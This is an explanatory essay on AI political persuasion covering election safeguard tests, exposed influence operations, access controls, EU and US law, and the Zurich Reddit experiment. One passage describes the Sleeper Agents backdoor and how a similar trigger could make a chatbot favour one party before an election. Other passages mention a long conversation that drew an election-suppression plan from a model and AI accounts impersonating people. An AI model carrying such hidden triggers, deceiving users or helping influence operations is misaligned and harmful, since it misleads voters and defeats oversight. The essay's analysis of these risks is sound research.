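Anthropic has published more of its own test results. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave its models 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or about one mistake. Including legitimate requests matters because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing to discuss elections.

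The models did worse in simulated conversations in which someone gradually built up an influence operation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time. A determined operator can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 71% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures give Anthropic more chances to notice the account. The company also says it adds monitoring and further instructions when it deploys the models, so these scores don't measure the whole defence.

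A journalist found a similar weakness when testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* that a very long conversation led the model to draft a plan for discouraging Americans from voting.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation by themselves. With their normal training and safeguards, the latest models refused almost every task. Without the safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, and the company judged that even these two would still need substantial human direction. Refusals therefore matter more than they used to, because models are increasingly able to do what they refuse to do. Refusals would offer no protection if someone stole the model or if an open-weight model reached the same level.

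These tests measure whether the models follow Anthropic's rules, which have become less strict. A request to write an honest campaign advert would have broken the rules in 2024, but Claude loses marks in the 2026 test for refusing one. Public pressure may have contributed to this change, since American conservatives have accused AI companies of bias. Bernard notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic measure a model's bias, both count a refusal to discuss certain political topics against it.

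### Exposing influence operations

Since February 2024, OpenAI has regularly published reports on covert operations that used its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the most elaborate Russian one. The operation centred on the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars, including Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, and published a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site had linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong person's name.

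The operators used ChatGPT for a fairly small part of this. It wrote social media posts promoting the institute, replies to real users of the newsletter site Substack, and German posts criticising Ukraine and the European Union. They also used it to make logos for a dozen channels on the messaging app Telegram. The website's articles and country reports did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, but the operators hid their location with VPNs, services that route internet traffic through another country.

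The table compares this operation with three others that OpenAI exposed. Details of the earliest come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and a companion report, OpenAI (2025). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers the Chinese accounts, and Newsroom America's *Washington Post Reports Iranian Campaign Planted AI-Written Articles in U.S. News Outlets* (2026) covers the Iranian campaign.

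| Exposed | Probable origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Russia | Prompts for making videos with other AI tools | 172 followers on its main X account about Africa |
| June 2026 | China | Comments and images about data centres and US tariffs | No sign of meaningful spread beyond its own accounts |
| August 2026 | Russia | Social media posts, replies and logos | Few views for most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on its Telegram channels |
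| October 2026 | Iran | About 100 fake articles | At least 20 US news outlets published them |

Most of these operations attracted little attention, which fits the argument that reaching an audience is harder than writing a message. The Iranian campaign avoided this problem by placing its articles in outlets that already had readers. The operations used AI mainly to write faster, in better English and in more languages, and none seems to have relied on the long personal conversations that changed beliefs in experiments. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a covert operation drew many people into such conversations.

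Closing the accounts did not necessarily end the operations. The Russian group exposed in October 2025 had come back after an earlier ban, and it was writing video prompts for models that OpenAI doesn't control. OpenAI also reported more cases of the same people using several companies' models. The August ban took away the Burke Institute's source of posts, but the website and the Telegram channels did not depend on ChatGPT. The operators could carry on with another model or write the posts themselves.

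The information that comes with the bans may be more valuable than the bans themselves. The operators of the Burke Institute campaign told ChatGPT, in Russian, to remove any signs that a Russian had written their English comments. This request helped connect the supposedly Israeli institute to Russia. OpenAI also learned about the wider campaign by following up the posts. In October 2026, it reported that other Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, and that these updates linked Russia to campaigns nobody had previously attributed to it (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). The users of the accounts linked to China also asked for help with their work reports, and for code to automate social media logins (OpenAI, 2026, *June 2026 Threat Report*). An operation that ran an open-weight model on its own computers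 would leave no such records with the developer.

In September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that it had disrupted a business that sold influence to commercial clients and used its model Claude to write for about 70 fraudulent news outlets. More than 250 fake accounts amplified the articles, according to Stokel-Walker.

Outsiders mostly have to trust the companies' reports of these cases. A company decides which investigations to publish, and it may have an interest in the subject. The Chinese accounts, for example, criticised the data centres that OpenAI depends on and falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI acknowledged that the operation was exploiting real public concerns about electricity prices. Its finding may well be right, but a company investigating covert criticism of its own industry has a reason to overstate the importance of foreign involvement.

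### The 2026 midterms

Both companies added safeguards before the American midterm elections on 3 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT gave people voting information from Democracy Works, a non-profit, and vote counts from the Associated Press. OpenAI refused political adverts. When someone asked for an image of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, ChatGPT drew a cartoon instead of a realistic picture. This made it harder to fake a photograph of, say, a six-hour queue at a polling station, but still allowed satire.

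In the last week of October, OpenAI also opened an Election Operations Center, which journalists called a "war room". WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that it was to stay open until officials had counted all the votes. It brought together the company's teams to watch for misuse and respond quickly. *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) adds that the centre watched for OpenAI's own models acting in a "rogue" way. The announcements described what the centre would do, but they are not evidence of what it caught.

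Before the vote, Anthropic reported in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week included requests that broke its election rules. That would be about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double the estimate.

A low rate is reassuring about ordinary users but is weak evidence about organised operations. A single conversation can produce hundreds of fake comments, so harm may not be proportional to the number of conversations. The analysis covered only Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, so it would miss a campaign tool built on Claude through Anthropic's developer service. It would also miss any violations that Anthropic's methods didn't recognise.

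A month after the vote, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that misuse had "remained rare". Legitimate use grew, with conversations specifically about elections or voting rising from about 0.5% of American conversations on Claude.ai in the earlier sample to more than 5% on Election Day. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. For less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide how to vote.

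A voter in the fluoride example could therefore get persuasive advice without any campaign running a chatbot. Rules on political use restrict what users and deployers do with a model, so they don't cover a slanted answer to an honest question. The companies try to prevent slanted answers through training and system prompts. Before the midterms, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness across political views. A small slant could still matter in a local contest where few people vote and many voters know little about the options.

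Simple mistakes may have been a bigger problem than rule-breaking. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 voter guides written by AI chatbots, which found error rates of up to 48% on basic information. That is the worst result, not the normal error rate. These errors didn't require anyone to break a rule, so better enforcement would not have prevented them.

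### What difference did the rules make?

The rules probably have the most effect on organisations that act under their own names. A political party, a health department or a well-known charity has a reputation to protect and could lose an account it relies on, as Delphi did. Such organisations are unlikely to build a public campaign chatbot on ChatGPT while OpenAI forbids it. The rules may therefore have prevented a fair amount of political persuasion by chatbot, the most effective form tested, although nobody can count the chatbots that campaigns decided not to build.

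The rules mainly burden the same organisations. A dental association that follows them will not run a chatbot that argues for the fluoride measure, while an anonymous opponent can ignore the rules and use another model. Anthropic's narrower rule avoids some of this problem because it lets honest groups respond in the same format. It also allows much more political persuasion, including by wealthy campaigns that could afford to reach far more people than their opponents.

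The rules seem to delay covert operators and put them at risk of exposure more than they prevent their work. They can return under new accounts or move to other models, and they would not need the best model available. Moving would also make them harder to study, because investigators would lose the kind of records that exposed the Burke Institute.

There is little evidence on how the rules would work against an incumbent trying to stay in power. OpenAI's ban applies to all users, so it formally covers a president's office as well as a challenger's campaign. But the influence operations described here were foreign or commercial, and a company risks much less by suspending an anonymous Russian account than by suspending its own government's. A government could threaten the company's contracts, change the laws the company works under, or choose a developer with weaker rules.

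We can't tell from the published evidence how much the rules have prevented. We don't know how many operations went undetected, and the ones that companies catch may be less skilful than the ones they miss. No comparable election took place with the same models and no rules. Bernard found that Google's latest bulletin on influence operations mentioned none that used Google's own generative AI. Perhaps nobody had tried, or Google had not detected them, or it had chosen not to report them. Companies could make their claims easier to check by reporting how many accounts they closed for political violations, and by letting outside researchers run harmless imitation campaigns to test how many are detected.

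## Can access controls or law keep persuasive systems to approved users and uses?

Under their usage policies, AI companies let almost anyone open an account, then act against users who break the rules. With access controls, developers vet people before letting them use a model. Developers already do this for models that are good at hacking or biology, but no large developer appears to do it for persuasive models. Laws can also apply to people no developer has vetted, including those who run open-weight models, but regulators have hardly used them against persuasive AI.

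### How a gate would work

Suppose a developer trained a model to be as persuasive as possible and wanted only vaccination programmes to use it. The developer would have to run the model on its own servers, because anyone with a copy could retrain it or pass it on. A health agency would apply with proof of its identity, a description of the people it wanted to reach, and a draft system prompt. The developer would review the prompt, ideally with outside medical experts, and then lock it so that the agency could update clinic addresses and vaccine guidance but could not change what the chatbot argued for.

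The developer would log every conversation and the prompt in use at the time. Independent auditors would read a random sample of the logs and talk to the chatbot while posing as parents. If the chatbot began praising the health minister, the developer could cut off the agency's access that day.

The locked prompt is the most important part of the scheme, because rewording one line is enough to make a model argue the opposite side. If an approved agency could write its own prompts, the scheme's safety would depend on whoever ran the agency next. The locked prompt is also a good place for a truth constraint, since the agency could not remove the constraint.

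Access controls would achieve little if the public version of the model were almost as persuasive, and it might be, since persuasion training has added little to how persuasive commercial models are. The developer would therefore also have to stop its public models from arguing for contested positions, which would affect far more people than the access controls.

### What carries over from cybersecurity and biology

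Anthropic has the most developed system of this kind. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas. Mythos goes only to security teams and life scientists who pass a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The safeguards make very little difference to ordinary users. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

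When Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June 2026, a weaker model answered the requests that Fable's filters flagged, and users received a notice about the switch. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to the trade site VKTR. The company also planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

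| Feature | Cybersecurity and biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Checks that the applicant does security or life-science work | Works for identity, but a genuine health agency can still have partisan aims |
| Permissions by field | Biology safeguards off, cybersecurity safeguards on | Could allow vaccines and exclude elections |
| Filters on the public version | Flag a small share of sessions | Would struggle, because people can argue about anything |
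| Logs | Kept for 30 days by default | Useful, but an election dispute may last longer |
| Revocation | The company can withdraw access | Works while the model stays on the company's servers |

Filters are the control least suited to keeping persuasive systems to approved users and uses, because the wording of a request for an argument rarely reveals its purpose. A filter strict enough to stop a propaganda office would also block much ordinary writing.

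Logs also raise privacy concerns, because parents may tell a vaccine chatbot about a child's illness or their own fears. Anthropic is preparing an option that runs automated monitoring on records kept in the customer's own systems. A health agency might prefer this for privacy, but if it misused the chatbot, it would hold the evidence of its own misuse.

The risk also falls on different people. A company that hires security testers has usually agreed to let them attack its systems, but parents who talk to a persuasive chatbot haven't applied for anything or agreed to any terms. A fair scheme would have to tell parents that they are talking to an AI, who runs it, and what it is trying to persuade them to do.

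### How long would a gate last?

Access controls can delay the spread of an ability only until someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability. On general benchmarks, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

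*How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated a longer gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

On these estimates, if a developer gave only approved users a much more persuasive system in January of an American election year, anyone might be able to download an equivalent between April and November, possibly before the election. But none of the estimates measures persuasion. Persuasiveness depends heavily on post-training, so open-weight models could catch up sooner than general benchmarks suggest, or later if nobody released a model with that training.

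A few months could still give researchers time to test the new system on volunteers and give social media platforms time to prepare for campaigns that use it. But someone planning a campaign may not need the newest model, since GPT-4o was already persuasive and open-weight models have long since passed it on general benchmarks.

The short gap also helps, because open-weight models make it harder for one side to have sole access to the most persuasive AI. An opposition party that failed a developer's vetting could run its own chatbot in reply. It would still need an audience, and probably rented computers, so it would be at a disadvantage against a government.

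### Governments as approved users

Vetting favours large, official organisations because they can prove who they are and have lawyers to complete the forms. A national health ministry would probably pass, while a group of volunteer doctors or a small opposition party might not. But a government that wants to stay in office past a legal limit would control the ministry and therefore its access to the system.

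Governments may also help decide who else gets access. In 2026 Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government approved this and lifted export controls. The Decoder had reported that Anthropic would widen access "in coordination with the US government". Consulting a government makes sense for a system that can find flaws in power stations or banks. But if the same arrangement applied to political persuasion, an incumbent could help decide which organisations received the most persuasive system before an election.

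A developer could reduce this risk by approving a narrow use instead of a whole institution. A licence for a vaccine chatbot might specify which vaccines it could discuss and whom it could contact, bar it from discussing political candidates or the government's record, and expire after a year. The licence could also require an outside body, such as a medical college or a parliamentary committee with opposition members, to approve any change to the chatbot's goal. Publishing the prompt would let journalists check the chatbot's answers against it.

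A company with government contracts may be reluctant to enforce the licence against a government. Legislatures can help by limiting what agencies may do with public money. The US Congress has long barred agencies from spending on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised. In 2015 its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule by getting people to share a social media message about a water regulation without identifying the agency as its author. The same reasoning seems to cover an agency that secretly ran a persuasive chatbot. But the auditor can only report a violation, so the rule is weak when the president's party controls Congress and doesn't want to act.

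### Who checks the developer?

Even strict vetting of users leaves the developer's own staff with access. Some of them can change system prompts, retrain models or use versions that don't refuse requests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus partly on this risk in their work on AI-enabled coups. They want companies to apply rules against helping with power grabs to employees as well as customers. They also propose audits for secret loyalties and arrangements that keep any one person from controlling the most capable systems.

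The South Africa incident with Grok in May 2025 shows why such checks are needed. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and admitted that someone had got around its process for reviewing changes. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts, promised to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Published prompts make it easier for outsiders to notice a change, but they also need a way to confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. Even a genuine prompt does not reveal what the developer has trained into the model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer could conceivably use a similar trigger to make a chatbot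 favour one party only in the last weeks before an election, and tests earlier in the year would miss it.

Auditors have had some success at finding hidden goals in models. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it. A real case could be harder, because these teams knew they were in an auditing exercise and the goal had nothing to do with politics. Still, the result is a good reason to give outside auditors much more access than an ordinary customer has.

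A developer could also hide misuse by keeping a highly persuasive version secret, so that auditors wouldn't know it exists. Protecting staff who report this to regulators or the press may therefore be as important as any technical check.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Laws apply to the person who uses a system, whether or not a developer approved that person. The most relevant is the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, but only if three conditions hold (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, Osborne Clarke, 2026). The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers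 systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left both bans unchanged.

An honest vaccine chatbot would be legal, since it would count as lawful persuasion and should not harm anyone. A chatbot that invented evidence to stop parents vaccinating would probably be illegal. Repeating the bunking experiments on the public would be harder to classify, because the ban concerns decisions and those experiments mainly measured beliefs.

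It is also unclear whether changing someone's vote counts as significant harm, even if a chatbot did it by lying. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, a plain-language summary from Denmark's digital regulator, explains that harm can be serious because it affects many people or because it affects one person badly. On that reading, stealing an election by deception might qualify. Prosecution would be much harder if the chatbot used only true, carefully selected facts.

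The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban broadly in some respects. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, it covers even systems that an organisation builds and uses in-house. Under the guidelines, companies that sell general-purpose systems should build in safeguards, forbid customers to use them for banned practices, and give instructions on human oversight. Researchers may still study manipulative techniques, including in systems they build solely for science. However, the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

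The Act is weakest against governments. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and each member state decides to what extent regulators may fine its public bodies. An incumbent who wanted to influence soldiers or officials might describe the project as national security work.

### Rules for political advertising and chatbots

The AI Act also classifies as high-risk systems meant to influence elections or how people vote, unless they only help a campaign with its internal organisation. The makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the July amendments postponed these rules to 2 December 2027.

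A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Political adverts must carry a label and identify who paid for them. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting online, and may not profile them using sensitive information such as their ethnicity or political opinions. The regulation defines advertising broadly enough that it probably covers a chatbot on a campaign's own website. It exempts official public information that isn't designed to influence a vote, which should include a health department's vaccine chatbot. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, so honest campaigns have also lost a way to reach voters.

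More than two dozen US states had passed laws on political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) by the end of 2025. Texas passed the first in 2019. Some ban deceptive deepfakes shortly before an election, and others require a label. These laws generally don't apply to chatbots that persuade people through typed conversation, the form of AI persuasion with the best experimental evidence.

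California's 2019 bot law comes closer. It forbids using a bot to influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot, if the user intends to deceive people about the content of the messages. Disclosing that it is a bot is enough to comply. Utah, Maine and other states also have disclosure rules, but mostly for commerce or companion chatbots.

| Rule | Applies from | What an openly run campaign chatbot has to do |
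|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | February 2025 | Avoid manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm |
| EU disclosure rule for AI | August 2026 | Tell people they are talking to an AI |
| EU high-risk rules | December 2027 | Manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight |
| EU political advertising rules | October 2025 | Name its sponsor and get consent for targeting |
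| California's bot law | July 2019 | Avoid deceiving voters while posing as a person |
| State deepfake laws | 2019 onwards | Usually nothing, if it only exchanges text |

Disclosure rules are easy for honest organisations to follow, but they may not weaken persuasion much, since participants in the conspiracy and election experiments usually knew they were talking to an AI. Naming the sponsor might weaken it more if it made the chatbot seem partisan.

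### Free speech

The First Amendment limits how much further US states can go. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Under that ruling, the government cannot punish speech merely for being false. A state that banned chatbots from making false political claims would therefore need a stronger justification, such as preventing fraud or interference with voting.

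Courts have applied similar reasoning to AI. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian laws on election deepfakes, which Christopher Kohls had challenged after posting a parody advert with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The judge found that one law violated the First Amendment and that the other conflicted with a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

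Disclosure rules have stronger legal support. In Citizens United (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring political adverts to identify their sponsors, while removing limits on corporate political spending. But in 1995 it had protected the right of an Ohio woman, Margaret McIntyre, to hand out anonymous leaflets about a school tax. A state could probably require a large campaign to label its chatbot, but it would have more trouble forcing a private citizen to disclose that AI had helped write a leaflet.

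It is less clear whether a chatbot's words count as speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they do. Even if a chatbot has no speech rights, the campaign that runs it and the people who want to hear from it do.

These limits protect citizens from the government and do not give government agencies a right to defy the legislature. Congress could therefore bar federal agencies from running persuasive chatbots on political subjects with much less constitutional difficulty than it would face in banning such chatbots for everyone. Such a law would restrict one of the most dangerous users without restricting private debate.

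### Has anyone enforced these laws?

The EU's ban on manipulation took effect in February 2025, but regulators could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. That day, the EU's AI Office also gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New disclosure rules, meant partly to reduce deception and manipulation, began to apply the same day (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

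Regulators were short-staffed. The EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Member states were due to name their national contact points by August 2025, but in March 2026 the official list contained only eight of 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

The first big test of the Act concerns hacking, not persuasion. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Denmark's regulator announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries. By early December there was no sign that any European regulator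 had fined a company for running a manipulative chatbot.

The Commission has also decided against a broader ban for now. Respondents to a 2025 consultation suggested prohibiting AI-generated personas for political messaging. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) lists this among ideas that did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition, given the state of the technology and the incidents on record. Its incident data ended in May 2025, before the largest experiments on political persuasion were published. The data also came mostly from media coverage, so they would not include covert campaigns that nobody had noticed.

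American regulators have acted against the use of AI in an election at least once. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the Democratic primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, though a state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The fine was for transmitting false caller ID, so sending voters the same message through a chatbot would not have broken that rule.

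## When do the benefits justify building persuasive systems?

A persuasive chatbot is worth building only if it treats people fairly and does enough good, compared with a leaflet or another ordinary message, to outweigh any misuse it makes more likely. A chatbot can fail this test even if it is legal, accurate and run by a vetted health agency. A vaccine chatbot that runs on a model anyone can already use probably adds little risk of misuse, so the decision depends mainly on whether it does more good than a leaflet. The answer may be different for a model specially trained to persuade or for the industry as a whole.

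### Persuading people for their own good

A persuasive method can be unfair even when its purpose is good. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of supermarkets that place fruit and vegetables at eye level to nudge customers towards healthy eating, and notes that such nudges are ethically contested. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that a system meant to improve people's health or learning may still manipulate them.

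Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion has transparent goals as well as sound evidence. For a health chatbot, this suggests four conditions. People should be able to check its evidence. They should know that it is an AI, who operates it, and what its aim is. They should have agreed to the conversation and be able to leave without losing anything. A clinic that made parents finish a chat before they could book an appointment would fail the last condition, even if everything the chatbot told them was true.

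The charge of paternalism is weak against a chatbot that meets these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyzes paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because you think it will benefit them. A parent who chooses to talk to a chatbot that openly promotes vaccination has consented.

But people who agree to a conversation with a chatbot have not necessarily agreed to a one-sided one. Suppose a chatbot leaves out a rare side effect because mentioning it would put some parents off a vaccine that is well worth having. Its claims are all true and its conclusion is right, but the designer has made the decision for parents who wanted information to make it themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation lists understating an option's disadvantages as an example of a manipulative tactic. A fair chatbot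 would mention the side effect and explain how rare it is.

Philosophers disagree about why manipulation is wrong. A common answer is that it undermines people's autonomy, but Sophie Gibert argues in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (abstract on Soziopolis) that it violates people's rights against interference by others. The difference could matter for a smoker who asks an app to frighten them into quitting. Fear might undermine the smoker's autonomy by clouding their reasoning, but people can usually waive a right against interference, so Gibert's view seems to make the app easier to justify. A parent who asks a chatbot about side effects has not waived that right.

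### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a method in which AI models drafted 16 replies to each post and another model chose the best one in a knockout tournament. The winning reply was posted after a random delay from an account that appeared to belong to a person. For some posts, a model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

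| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% |
| AI without personal details | 17% |
| AI retrained on past winning comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The comparison with humans probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the human average includes casual comments, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts. But the AI that used personal details also did better than about 98% of the forum's most successful regular users. It is less certain whether anyone's opinion really changed, because awarding a delta is partly a courtesy and the researchers did not follow up with people. They also had to drop more than half of the 1,061 posts they had replied to, because they were later deleted.

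The accounts made many of their arguments as invented people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. The model labelled 43% as claiming an identity in the first person and 65% as appealing to personal experience. Readers cannot check an anonymous stranger's account of being raped the way they can look up a statistic.

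The researchers argued that the setting was ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their views. They also said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. The university agreed that the insights were important and considered the risks minimal, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people would no longer trust that they were debating other people, which would damage the forum.

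The argument about the setting is partly right, because these users had agreed to let strangers try to change their minds. But they had not agreed to talk to an AI, to let it profile them, or to hear from made-up witnesses. Although they could ignore any comment, they couldn't withdraw from the experiment because they didn't know about it.

The study also probably did not need this much secrecy. Costello and colleagues told people they were talking to an AI, warned them that some information might be inaccurate, and corrected the false claims afterwards. Velez and colleagues studied hidden persuasion, but their participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. With either design, the Zurich team could not have learned how AI performs among unsuspecting people on a public forum. But they could still have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that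 they were happy to help researchers who approached them in advance.

The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in advance and recommended telling participants as much as possible, according to Swissinfo. But the university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish their results formally.

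Jaidka and Ahmed argue that requiring AI accounts to identify themselves would not be enough, and that auditors should also examine how a system makes itself seem credible. They suggest that researchers consult communities as well as individuals, and that future guidelines ban AI from impersonating people in public debates. By the same reasoning, a health chatbot should not make up a story about a child who died of measles, even if it is labelled as an AI.

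### Who decides what is true?

If a persuasive chatbot may use only accurate claims, someone has to decide which claims are accurate. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard applies to what the system said, regardless of whether it believed the statement or whether anyone was harmed. A test of belief would be hard to apply to a machine and might reward systems for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

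Evans and colleagues propose that certification bodies assess whether a system is reliably truthful and that adjudication bodies rule on challenged statements. They warn that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. To reduce the risk, they suggest that the rules target only egregious untruths, that AI systems remain free to propose unconventional theories, and that the bodies not treat their past rulings as strongly binding.

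The CDC has since provided an example of the danger. For years its website stated that research had found no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 the agency replaced this with a statement that denying any link was "not an evidence-based claim", because research had not ruled one out (HealthDay, *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage*, 2025). Rudy (2025) reported in *CDC quietly changes vaccine and autism stance after years of controversy* that the new page also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link.

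AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) called the change to the page false, citing nearly three decades of research on millions of people. In December, the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee found no causal link between vaccines and autism (WHO, 2025). WHO had also commissioned a new review of studies published since 2010.

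A chatbot that drew its answers from the CDC's website could have changed its advice overnight, even if its prompt stayed the same. A check on individual claims might not have caught the problem, because the statement that studies have not ruled out an effect is arguably true. Studies can never completely rule out a very small or rare effect, so the same could be said of almost any supposed harm. The statement misleads by making a well-tested claim sound like an open question, which is a form of paltering.

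Official vaccine advice has also become less consistent. In August 2026 President Trump ordered changes that would cut the number of diseases covered by federal childhood vaccine recommendations from 17 to 11, if the CDC and its advisers put them into effect, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s Executive Order Means for Childhood Vaccinations*. Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026) reported that Trump publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism, although Kennedy, the health secretary, had produced no evidence of a link. KFF expected little immediate effect, in *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), because courts had blocked similar changes and states were increasingly setting their own policies. Parents may therefore get different advice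 from their state and the federal government, and a vaccine chatbot has to follow one of them.

The chatbot's designers cannot just keep the old advice, because health agencies sometimes change their recommendations for good reasons. It would be better for the chatbot to rely on published studies and several bodies independent of one another, give the source and date of each claim, and tell parents when official bodies disagree. It should not wait for every agency to agree before rebutting a false claim, because then a single politically controlled agency could block the rebuttal. If the evidence itself is divided, which it is not for vaccines and autism, the chatbot should explain the disagreement and stop trying to persuade.

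### Weighing the benefits of one tool

Once a chatbot meets these standards of fairness and accuracy, its builders still have to weigh its benefits against the risk of misuse. A simple rule is to build it only if:

> gain over the next best message > loss from misuse × rise in the probability of misuse that the tool causes

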